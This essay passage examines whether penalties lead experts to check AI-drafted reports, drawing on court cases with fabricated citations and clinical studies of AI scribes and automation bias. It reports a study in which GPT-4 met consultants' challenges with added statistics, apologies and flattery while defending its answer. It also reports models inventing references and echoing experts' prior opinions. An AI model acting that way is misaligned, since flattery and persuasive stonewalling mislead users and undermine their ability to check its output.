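Careful experts may be punished too, perhaps because a hostile reader decides that their prose sounds like a machine's. The engineer's incentive to check should therefore depend on how much checking lowers her chance of a penalty. If careless engineers face a 6% chance of the penalty and careful ones a 3% chance, checking reduces her expected loss by only $1,500, and she will skip it even though 6% is above the threshold. According to Rolin, trust in science rests partly on the fair and reliable evaluation of scientists, and this example suggests that unfair penalties are also weaker deterrents.

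The condition leaves out the town's loss. If a wrong weight limit would cost the town $1 million and 4% of unchecked drafts contain one, an unchecked draft costs the town $40,000 on average, so a $2,000 check is worth paying for. The engineer considers only her own $50,000 and the chance, p, of losing it. The view holds if the penalty makes her act as though the town's loss were her own, but the councillors can't tell whether it does because they don't know p.

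### Objections from philosophers of science

Hardwig considered the self-interest account in 1991 and replied that there are "no 'people-proof' institutions". He accepted that better institutions could reduce, but not remove, the need to rely on people's character. One reason is that somebody has to detect the dishonesty. The county might employ a reviewer to read every bridge report, but she has other work to do, and she can sign an unread review as easily as the engineer can sign an unread draft. If penalties are supposed to keep the reviewer honest, somebody has to check her work too.

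This regress need not go on forever. The philosopher Stephen Turner, whom Rolin discusses, compares the evaluation of scientists to a market. People who have to rely on strangers want certificates, such as degrees or publication in a good journal, and the bodies that issue reliable certificates gain credibility, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. But Turner's market works well only if no certifier has a monopoly, and an engineer's licensing board normally has one.

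Frost-Arnold argues that the account idealises both detection and punishment. As Rolin reports her later work, peer reviewers judge whether a paper is original, significant and well argued, but peer review was not designed to audit every stage of the research. The council's procedure for accepting a bridge report is weaker still, since the council checks only that the report has arrived and has a seal. Editors and universities can usually enforce discipline only locally. Junior scientists seem to know this. They look for signs of good character in potential collaborators, because no sanction will give them back two years wasted on a sloppy one.

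Frost-Arnold adds that monitoring can make things worse, because some scientists take it as disrespect and stop trying to live up to the expectations of those who monitor them. In her dissertation, she explains that theories that assume self-interest leave out people who act from a sense of duty. An engineer who checks every draft because that is what engineers do never works out whether p is above 4%. If the county starts demanding time-stamped proof that she opened each page, she may begin to work it out. How often this happens probably varies by trade. Airline pilots fly with recorders running, and most still seem to take pride in flying well.

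Wilholt's objection is harder to answer, because it would stand even if detection and punishment were perfect. He thinks that believing an expert means trusting her to weigh the risks of different errors well, which is a moral judgement. Say that the standards allow the engineer to use either of her two conflicting thickness readings, one giving a limit of 18 tonnes and the other 14. No board will discipline her for either choice, so the threat of discipline cannot make her choose well. It may even bias her, because a collapse would ruin her and a needless detour would not harm her. A purely selfish engineer will therefore choose 14 tonnes, and the dairy's lorries will go the long way round for twenty years. If a model makes the choice while drafting the report, a selfish signer has no reason even to notice it, as long as the result is within the standards.

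Rolin concludes that the self-interest account works best as a supplement to evidence about character. That seems right, but it leaves open how much trust penalties can justify when evidence about character is scarce.

### Whether science needs trust at all

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues that scientists could do without trusting one another, which is useful to anyone who wants to depend mainly on penalties. He defines trusting a colleague as believing and acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports. Relying on her means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. (This is narrower than the sense of "rely" used so far, which also covers relying on a bridge.) A baseball manager puts his best hitter in the line-up without trusting him to hit the ball, because he knows the man will miss more often than not. A lost hiker who gets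 hesitant directions from a stranger follows them, and asks again when she meets someone else. It doesn't matter whether the hitter and the stranger are trying out of goodwill, habit or self-interest.

Machery mentions a senior scientist who discovered that one of her postdocs had been making up data. She had stopped reviewing his original records after his first exciting results. She felt the discovery had shaken her deepest beliefs about research. Machery advises that she can rely on collaborators when she has real indications that they are competent and mean to get things right, so she need neither give up science nor go on trusting people against her better judgement.

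He sets laypeople aside, and much of the argument fails when we extend it to them. The hiker can ask the next person she meets, but the council has paid for one report and must put one number on a sign. Reliance in Machery's sense also justifies the councillors in believing only that 18 tonnes might be right, and they would still need some indication that the engineer was trying. An engineer who signs a draft she has not read is not trying, and her signature looks the same as anyone else's. A high enough chance of punishment might provide that indication, so the council still needs to know whether careless experts get caught.

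### Expert witnesses who submitted invented sources

If penalties work anywhere, they should work on expert witnesses in American courts. The other side pays lawyers to find their mistakes, and those lawyers can question them under oath in a deposition before the trial and demand documents through discovery. A judge can exclude an unreliable expert in a written opinion, which anyone thinking of hiring that expert later can read.

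*Kohls v. Ellison* was a challenge to a Minnesota law against deepfakes in elections. The state's attorney general hired Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, to explain the dangers of AI-generated video. Hancock gave bullet points to GPT-4o and asked it to write them up. He had put the word "cite" in his notes to remind himself to add references later, but the model added its own, including two to articles that did not exist. He did not notice, and signed the declaration under penalty of perjury.

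In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration. Baron reported in *The Mercury News* that Provinzino thought submitting fake information "shatters" the professor's credibility, and that she remarked on the irony of an expert on AI and misinformation making this mistake. Provinzino did not object to his using AI for research. According to *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a review of such cases by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the real issue was that experts cannot replace their own judgement with a model's answers.

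Hancock stood by the substance of his declaration, and he may well have been right about deepfakes. Throwing out a largely correct declaration by a leading scholar over two bad references would be odd on the accuracy view, but it makes sense on the self-interest account. A judge cannot measure how carefully an expert read a draft, but she can tell that a cited article does not exist, and punishing that error gives the next expert a reason to check the draft carefully.

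The punishment may fall on the wrong person. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, write that the consequences range from a mild admonishment to complete exclusion of the expert's opinions, which can lose a patent or copyright case for the party who hired the expert. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington ruled against a US Army nurse who had sued a company, saying it sold supplements tainted with amphetamines. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with citations that a chatbot made up. The nurse's own lawyers had recently incurred sanctions for much the same thing.

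Clients who stand to lose so much have a reason to supervise their experts, and their lawyers have a professional duty to do so. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, a law review article, argues that lawyers must consider each of the relevant conduct rules when an expert they employ uses generative AI. One of these rules forbids lawyers to offer evidence they know to be false. A lawyer who never asks how a report was written will seldom know that its evidence is false, so this rule alone gives lawyers a reason not to ask. The duty to supervise has to counter that incentive.

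### Errors that anyone can spot

The best-known case outside court followed the same pattern. In 2025 the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the federal employment department about a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used generative AI, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

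Nobody had asked Rudge to check the report. He happened to know the field well enough to find one of the titles preposterous, while the department had accepted and published the report without noticing anything wrong. The penalty was also mild. If a firm risks only having to return part of its fee, it can't lose more than the fee. A firm that saves a quarter of its fee by not checking, and would have to repay half if caught, comes out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught is above 50%. The bad publicity presumably cost Deloitte more than the refund did, but it's hard to say how much more.

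The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, and it had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Such counts can't show whether the problem is out of control or courts are catching it, though people cite them as proof of both. To estimate the chance that an unchecked filing is caught, we would need the total number that lawyers and experts signed without checking, and the database includes only those that somebody caught.

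Hancock, the nurse's expert and Deloitte were all caught because they cited references that didn't exist. This kind of error is unusual because detecting it takes no expertise. The council's clerk could do it in an hour, but only an engineer who thinks to look will find that a model averaged the thickness readings.

Another invented example shows how a better model can weaken deterrence. Suppose that an engineer faces a $50,000 penalty if a reader finds an error in a draft she signed, and that a full check costs her $2,000. Of the model's unchecked drafts, 10% contain an invented reference, which readers spot 60% of the time, and another 5% contain a bad engineering assumption, which they spot only 10% of the time. Her chance of exposure if she doesn't check is 6% plus 0.5%, for an expected loss of $3,250, so the check is worth its cost. Now suppose that a better model invents references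 in only 0.5% of drafts but makes bad assumptions as often as before. Her chance of exposure falls to 0.8% and her expected loss to $400, so she stops checking, even though bad assumptions, which can bring down a bridge, are just as common. The penalty would have to rise to $250,000 to make her start again.

Even with the older model, a shrewd engineer would have spent $100 looking up every reference instead of paying for the full check. That would have cut her expected loss from $3,250 to $250, so the remaining $1,900 of checking would not have been worth it. Penalties of this kind encourage experts to check their references and little else.

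The 10% figure for bad assumptions may rise, because an opponent can now ask a model to look for weak points in a report. But someone has to want to do that and be able to tell a real weakness from a spurious one.

### Experts who invented nothing

Courts have also rejected, and accepted, AI-assisted experts for reasons unrelated to invented sources. *Matter of Weber* was a New York court dispute over a trust that owned a rental property in the Bahamas. The beneficiary complained that the trustee had delayed selling it, and an expert witness estimated what the delay had cost. He had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but accounts differ on what for. Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony* describes him as drafting his report with it, while *Expert witness used Copilot to cross-check calculations, irking judge* (2025), from the accountants' professional bodies AICPA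 & CIMA, describes him as cross-checking his damages estimate.

Nobody found a specific fabrication in the report. But the expert could not remember what he had asked Copilot, or explain what sources it uses or how it uses them. According to Super Lawyers, the court found his testimony not credible, partly for these reasons. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on several of the court's computers and got slightly different totals. This test was a crude version of the robustness analysis that computational reliabilists recommend.

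In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, decided in New York in April 2025, a man was injured when the head came off a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, that he had bought and was hanging up. His expert, who had decades of experience in manufacturing and engineering, wrote a report on how the head should have been fixed to the handle. After finishing it, he asked ChatGPT the best way to secure a hammer head, and the answer agreed with him. The defendant argued that using ChatGPT made his testimony unreliable. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that the judge held a hearing and saw "little risk" that the query had affected the expert's judgement, since he had used it only to confirm an opinion already in his report.

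If the accountants' version of *Weber* is correct, the two experts did nearly the same thing, but only the one who knew about axe handles could defend his opinion without the chatbot. The answerability test set out above would separate them in roughly the same way, although it would require reasons for the figure rather than an explanation of how Copilot chooses its sources. Both judgements came from lower courts and depended on their particular facts, so they don't establish a general practice. They do suggest that competent questioning under oath can expose more than an expert's crude errors.

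### The prompts in the Watson Grinding trial

In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and damaged or destroyed hundreds of homes. Propylene had leaked from a hose and ignited when a worker turned on a light. Federal investigators found that the gas detection and alarm system had failed to alert workers. Many survivors sued 3M, which was responsible for inspecting that system. For one of the trials, 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) gives his fee as $90,000, at $475 an hour, for a 30-page report.

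Among the engineer's papers, the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated to them. They stopped his deposition for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, and he returned with 350 pages. Koebler (2026) published the prompts in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. In one, the engineer asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional" report defending 3M's standard of care and told it to show that 3M was "0% at fault". According to Irish Legal News' *US*, he asked it in the same prompt to show how his background suited him to give this opinion. He also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

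How much of the report came from ChatGPT is in dispute. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the plaintiffs claimed more than 80%, and Irish Legal News mentions a figure of 85 to 90%. According to Irish Legal News, the engineer admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had produced most of the report, but maintained that he was qualified as an expert.

3M tried to have its own witness disqualified, and the plaintiffs then called him themselves, which is unusual. On 10 August 2026 the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 plaintiffs and found 3M 30% responsible, according to the law firm Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). Plagiarism Today reports that 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

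Verdicts over the same explosion vary too much, for too many possible reasons, to show whether the prompts lost 3M the case. According to ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026), the verdict in this case was the third against the company. In November 2025 another jury awarded $118 million and assigned 3M 49% of the fault, according to a release that the plaintiffs' lawyers issued through EZ Newswire. In May 2026 a third jury decided that 3M was not responsible at all, as Martínez (2026) reported in *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*. The verdict of the jury that heard about the prompts fell between the other two.

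Their effect on the engineer is easier to predict. A writer at Plagiarism Today who has worked as an expert witness for decades says that a witness whose own side tries to disqualify him is "more or less done". He also says that losing a case does little harm to a witness whose work was authentic, because other lawyers will still hire him. If he is right, witnesses lose their reputations for bad work but not for bad luck, as the self-interest account requires, and L is very large. The engineer must have thought the chance of exposure tiny, or not thought about it at all. The second possibility is a problem for any theory that experts stay honest because they weigh the risk of being caught.

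### What saved prompts expose

Hired experts wanted to please their clients long before ChatGPT existed. An engineer who wondered in 1995 how to make his client look blameless left no record of it. Posner could only infer this kind of bias in Dura's consultants, but the jurors at the Watson Grinding trial could learn what the engineer had asked ChatGPT for.

The jurors also needed no engineering to understand the log of prompts. Hardwig gave laypeople few ways to find out whether there were grounds for refusing to defer that concerned the expert personally, such as an interest in the outcome. A log of prompts is about the best evidence of this that a layperson could have, because it shows whether the conclusion came before the inquiry and can show what the expert did not know. The expert's question about the photographs suggests that he did not know the equipment he was giving an opinion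 on, but he may just have wanted a part number, and jurors would have to hear his explanation to decide. A biased prompt also does not make the answer false, since a company might hire someone who asks for a verdict of no fault whether its case is poor or perfect.

Experts will learn from this. Will Moye, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told 404 Media that lawyers should make sure their experts are not working insincerely, "knowing you can subpoena the prompts". Some experts will respond by deleting their logs. That is risky, because being unable to produce or remember his prompts helped to discredit the witness in *Weber*, and some courts and professional bodies are now writing rules that require disclosure. Others will keep the logs and word their requests as if a jury were reading. An engineer who asks a model to assess how far 3M was at fault, purely because it will look better, has still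 asked a better question than the one in the log, and may get an answer that she and her client do not like. The self-interest account holds up fairly well here, since the wish to look good can improve an expert's work even if it doesn't make her more honest.

All this depends on someone having a reason to challenge the expert. The engineer who reports to the town council probably has 350 pages of conversation with a model too, and nobody will ask to see them unless something goes wrong. If she sets the limit too low, a haulage firm might pay a second engineer to challenge her report, because the detour costs it money every day. If she sets it too high, the firm benefits and the council gets fewer complaints, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

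## Do experts check what the model writes for them?

If nobody else has a reason to look for a mistake in the bridge report, the town depends on the engineer to find it before she signs. She could fail in three ways. She could sign the eleven pages without really reading them. She could read them and be persuaded by a mistake she wouldn't have made herself, such as a limit based on the average thickness of the plates instead of the thinnest plate. Or she could read a paragraph about metal fatigue carefully but lack the skill to see that it is wrong. A heavier penalty might make her read the draft, but it wouldn't give her that skill.

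Most of the evidence on how often these things happen comes from medicine, where many doctors already sign AI drafts and test cases usually have known answers.

### Clinic notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record, which the doctor then edits and signs. Much like the engineer who inspects the bridge and gives the model her notes, the doctor was there, so she can compare the draft with what she remembers if she reads it.

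Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to use an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The physicians rated 356 of their 7,545 drafts. They reported that 18% of these drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained something the scribe had made up, and 5.3% contained an error that could have done serious harm if left in the record. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Scribes have changed since 2024, so these error rates are out of date, but the physicians' habits may not have changed.

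For 960 of the notes, the vendor also counted edits. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and nothing in 14.9% of the notes. Some physicians changed about 2% of the words on average, and one changed 69%.

The 14.9% may include notes that someone read. The physicians found no fault with 68% of the drafts they rated, so even a careful reader would have left many notes alone. Changing 2% of the words can also be a thorough correction if one of them is a dose. Taylor and colleagues did not compare the signed notes with recordings of the consultations, which would be necessary to find out how many errors remained.

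Many doctors do seem to read their AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that they often correct names, doses and details of tests. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that when clinicians replaced the scribe's wording, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Hardwig wanted this kind of self-assessment from experts. Doctors also seem wary of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. But it is hard to tell from studies of edits whether the doctors who made none had read their drafts.

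Doctors seem to differ a good deal in how often they correct documents written by AI. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of documents. Yet 41% said they corrected nearly every document, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The last group may have good scribes, or may not be looking for errors.

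The drafts still need correcting. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 consultations, most of them recordings or transcripts from research collections, through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). A physician author judged 20 of 21 sampled errors to be real, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who signs a note like that almost certainly hasn't read it, because she would know that she hadn't examined the patient.

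The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a more lenient instruction, it accepted 79% of the possible errors instead of 9.3%, and the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. The scribes also had no access to patients' records, which a hospital's system would often supply. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented, the rate was 24.8%. Anyone who puts an error rate for drafts into the review formula therefore has to say which errors matter.

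People who know what the text should say can catch most mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions are harder to spot than other errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, explains why. A lawyer can look up a false citation, but nothing on the page points to a precedent the model missed. She can find it only by doing the research she gave the model to do. The doctor can check the note against her memory of the consultation, and the engineer would notice if the report left out a bearing she had inspected. But memory can't help either of them notice that the text leaves out a disease or type of failure nobody thought of.

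### Invented references in published papers

Invented references also appear in scientific papers. An author who signs a paper containing one has failed to check at least that reference.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in a collection of journal articles. Some genuine references never match anything, because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models were widely used. The rise implies 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. By August, invented references made up 0.27% of all references in the journal articles and 1.91% of those on SSRN, a server for social science and law.

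Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase in invented references came from papers with only a few of them, rather than from a small number of fraudulent papers full of them. They think a likely explanation is that models supply a mixture of real and invented references, and authors accept some without fully checking them. Later readers also caught few, since 85.3% of the invented references in preprints on the biology server bioRxiv were still there when a journal published the paper. Invented references were much rarer in papers by larger teams, perhaps because someone on a large team is more likely to check.

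Maxim Topaz and colleagues used a stricter method for an audit in *The Lancet*, counting only references they could individually identify as invented. About 1 in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate was 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 2,828 in 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives their total as 4,046 references in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number for biomedical journal articles in August 2025 alone. The two methods give very different totals, but both show a steep rise.

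Topaz and colleagues point out that some of these references may come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, companies that sell fake papers. In other cases, the author may have checked the argument line by line but skipped the reference list, as Hancock may have done with his court declaration. An invented reference is therefore weak evidence that nobody read the paper. The count also misses every unread paper in which the model got the references right, and there will be more of those as models improve.

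### Wrong advice that doctors accepted

To test whether a model persuades the people who read its output, researchers need to know when the output is wrong, and the simplest way is to plant errors. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did this in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on the uses and weaknesses of AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o if they wished. A randomly chosen half saw the recommendations as the model wrote them, and the rest saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

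Three doctors who did not know which version a physician had seen then scored the answers. Physicians with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, and those with the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect on those who looked at the flawed advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

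The trial compared physicians given flawed advice with physicians given good advice, and had no group without advice. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the good advice helping, so we can't tell whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. We also can't tell whether they weighed the advice and found it convincing or copied it to save time.

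*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on both questions. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

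In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. When physicians judged that none of the system's sources supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had to rate every source, so those who changed their minds did so after reading the argument against their answer.

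The numbers are small, so the true share who would give up a right answer in that situation could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. The researchers also didn't randomly assign physicians to see convincing or unconvincing sources. A physician who already leaned towards the system's answer may have read its sources more generously, although they told everyone to judge the sources separately from the answer.

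Written reasons seemed earlier to be an advantage of AI drafts over an image classifier's bare labels, because the engineer can check them. But they can also persuade her to accept the draft. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that when a system displays its reasoning step by step, users tend to see it as a superior thinker and defer to it, even though the steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. They report no experiment, and they recommend that designers stop asking models to give users reasons. That seems too strong for the engineer, who would then have no reasons to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment that supports part of their worry. Biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

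Some professionals try to check a draft by arguing with the model that wrote it. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who were using GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, the model added more statistics, then apologies and flattery, and kept defending its original answer. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be those who tried to check the output. Newer models may give way more readily, but that would not make them a better check. An engineer who asks the model whether 18 tonnes is right and gets a yes has learned very little beyond what was in the draft.

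### Skill, and the loss of it

An expert who accepts a wrong answer may have been persuaded by it, or may have been unable to see the error. Comparing people with different amounts of experience helps to separate the two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, using suggestions they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

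Long experience raised accuracy by about 26 points on the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. But the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of them wrong, and it's hard to believe they lacked the skill to read most of these images without help. Being persuaded by the suggestions was probably a larger problem for them than lack of skill. The experiment used images and invented suggestions, with a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate, so accuracy may not fall by the same amount in practice.

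Two smaller studies also suggest that experience protects against errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, more training was associated with much lower odds of error, though the sample was too small to estimate the difference precisely. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 drafts and found one that described a splint and dressing nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who wrote notes from this draft, five removed the splint and the least experienced left it in. This result rests on one draft and one doctor, who may just have been in a hurry.

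If experience protects experts, it matters whether they keep their skill once a machine does part of the work. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They seem to have become worse at finding adenomas on their own once they were used to the AI's help.

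The study did not assign patients at random to the two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. The task was also spotting things on a screen, which is very different from writing a report. There is not yet equally direct evidence that drafting with a model makes experts worse at judging drafts, but it is plausible, especially if Magnus is right that people do much of their thinking as they write. An engineer who has let a model do her load calculations for five years may be slower to notice that one of them uses an average, and nobody could tell this from her licence.

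### When the expert and the model do better together

The dermatologists made far fewer mistakes with AI than without it, and other trials have found the same. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, and one of them, chosen at random, could use AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists who did not know who had used it found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments with AMIE and 24.3% of those without. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments with AMIE and 37.4% of those without.

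These cardiologists did catch mistakes. In 6.5% of cases, they reported that AMIE had made up something likely to be significant, such as abnormal heart muscle tissue that no scan report mentioned. AMIE withdrew that claim when a cardiologist asked about it directly, unlike GPT-4 with the consultants. The cardiologists could look at the scans themselves, an advantage over AMIE, which worked from written reports. In another case, AMIE concluded that two measurements of a patient's heart must conflict, but the cardiologist checked the chart and saw that the patient had been treated between them.

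How the expert and model work together also matters. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused cases from an earlier trial in which access to ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly improved doctors' diagnoses. This time, 70 American clinicians used a version with special instructions. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, then the model listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own assessment first, and 85% when they saw the model's first. Among those who went first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they used the model and fell in 12.

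The model's diagnoses were less independent of the clinician's than they should have been. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the model was supposed to produce a separate list, but that list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, this happened in 3% of cases. A model that has been given an expert's opinion tends to agree with it, so the expert should be careful about taking that agreement as confirmation.

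All these trials show that experts do better with a model than alone, but none shows that the two together do better than the model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the average for the pairs. O'Sullivan and colleagues compared the pairs only with cardiologists working alone. For the dermatologists, the counts in Chanda and colleagues' paper imply that the system alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, five percentage points more than the physicians who had its help. The physicians corrected about 34% of its wrong answers and changed about 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of about three to one. By the review formula, they needed a ratio of more than seven to one to do better than the system alone.

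Note-writing is the clearest case in which an expert and a model together do better than either alone. *For the record* reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians drafted together with AI. Approval is a softer measure than accuracy, but the result makes sense. In the diagnostic quizzes, the model had all the information that the doctor had, so she could add only her judgement, which was on average no better than the model's. A doctor who was at the consultation, or a cardiologist who can see the scan, has information that the model lacks. The engineer has the same advantage on the parts of the report that rest on her two days under the bridge, but not on metal fatigue.

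### Whether checking weakens as drafts improve

If a physician changes fewer words in an AI scribe's drafts this year than last, the scribe may have improved or the physician may have stopped reading the drafts. No study seems to have followed the same experts through several generations of models and separated these two explanations, but there are reasons to expect experts to check less over time.

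Some of the reduction would be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Suppose that an error costs R minutes to fix if the reader finds it and c minutes to deal with later if she doesn't. She should stop reading when another minute costs more than it is likely to save, which happens when the chance that the draft still contains an error she has missed falls to

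κ / (c − R)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with later, she should stop checking when the chance that one remains is about 0.85%. This threshold does not depend on the model's error rate. If the model gets 10% of drafts wrong, she reads for about 12 minutes, and if it gets 2% wrong, she reads for about 4. Either way, about 0.85% of the drafts she signs still contain an error. Better drafts therefore save her time without making the signed text more accurate, until the model gets fewer than 0.85% of them wrong and she has no reason to check. If she counts only the consequences of errors for herself, as a purely selfish engineer would, c is smaller and she stops sooner.

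This assumes that she knows how often the model is wrong. If it gets 10% of drafts wrong and she believes the figure is 1%, she will read for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of the drafts she signs will contain an error. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked figures in briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the briefs contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures. After its review, 22.5% of the briefs still contained an error, while none did when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but Lijo cites an experiment with a similar result. Researchers gave consultants a task they had chosen because the model did it badly. The consultants who used AI finished sooner than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo notes that they may have trusted the model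 too much, or may have had little reason to care about the answer.

Lijo's ideal reader keeps searching at the same rate however rarely she finds anything, but people have trouble doing this. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss errors more often when errors are rare, and keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI system becomes more accurate. If so, the engineer becomes less likely to catch a given mistake as mistakes become rarer, even if she spends as long on each report. Signed reports may still contain fewer mistakes in total, but those that remain may be the hardest to see.

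An expert could reasonably stop checking if she knew the model was good enough. With the costs in Lijo's example, she would need to check 352 drafts on this kind of task and find them all correct to be 95% confident that the model's error rate was below 0.85%. An engineer who writes 20 bridge reports a year would need more than 17 years to do this, and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

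## Can a layperson still tell which expert to believe?

Suppose the dairy, tired of sending its lorries the long way round, hires its own engineer, who reports that the bridge can carry 25 tonnes. The councillors now have two signed reports and cannot check either. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice in this position could reasonably believe one expert over another without first becoming an expert. Socrates raises the same problem in one of Plato's dialogues, when he wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

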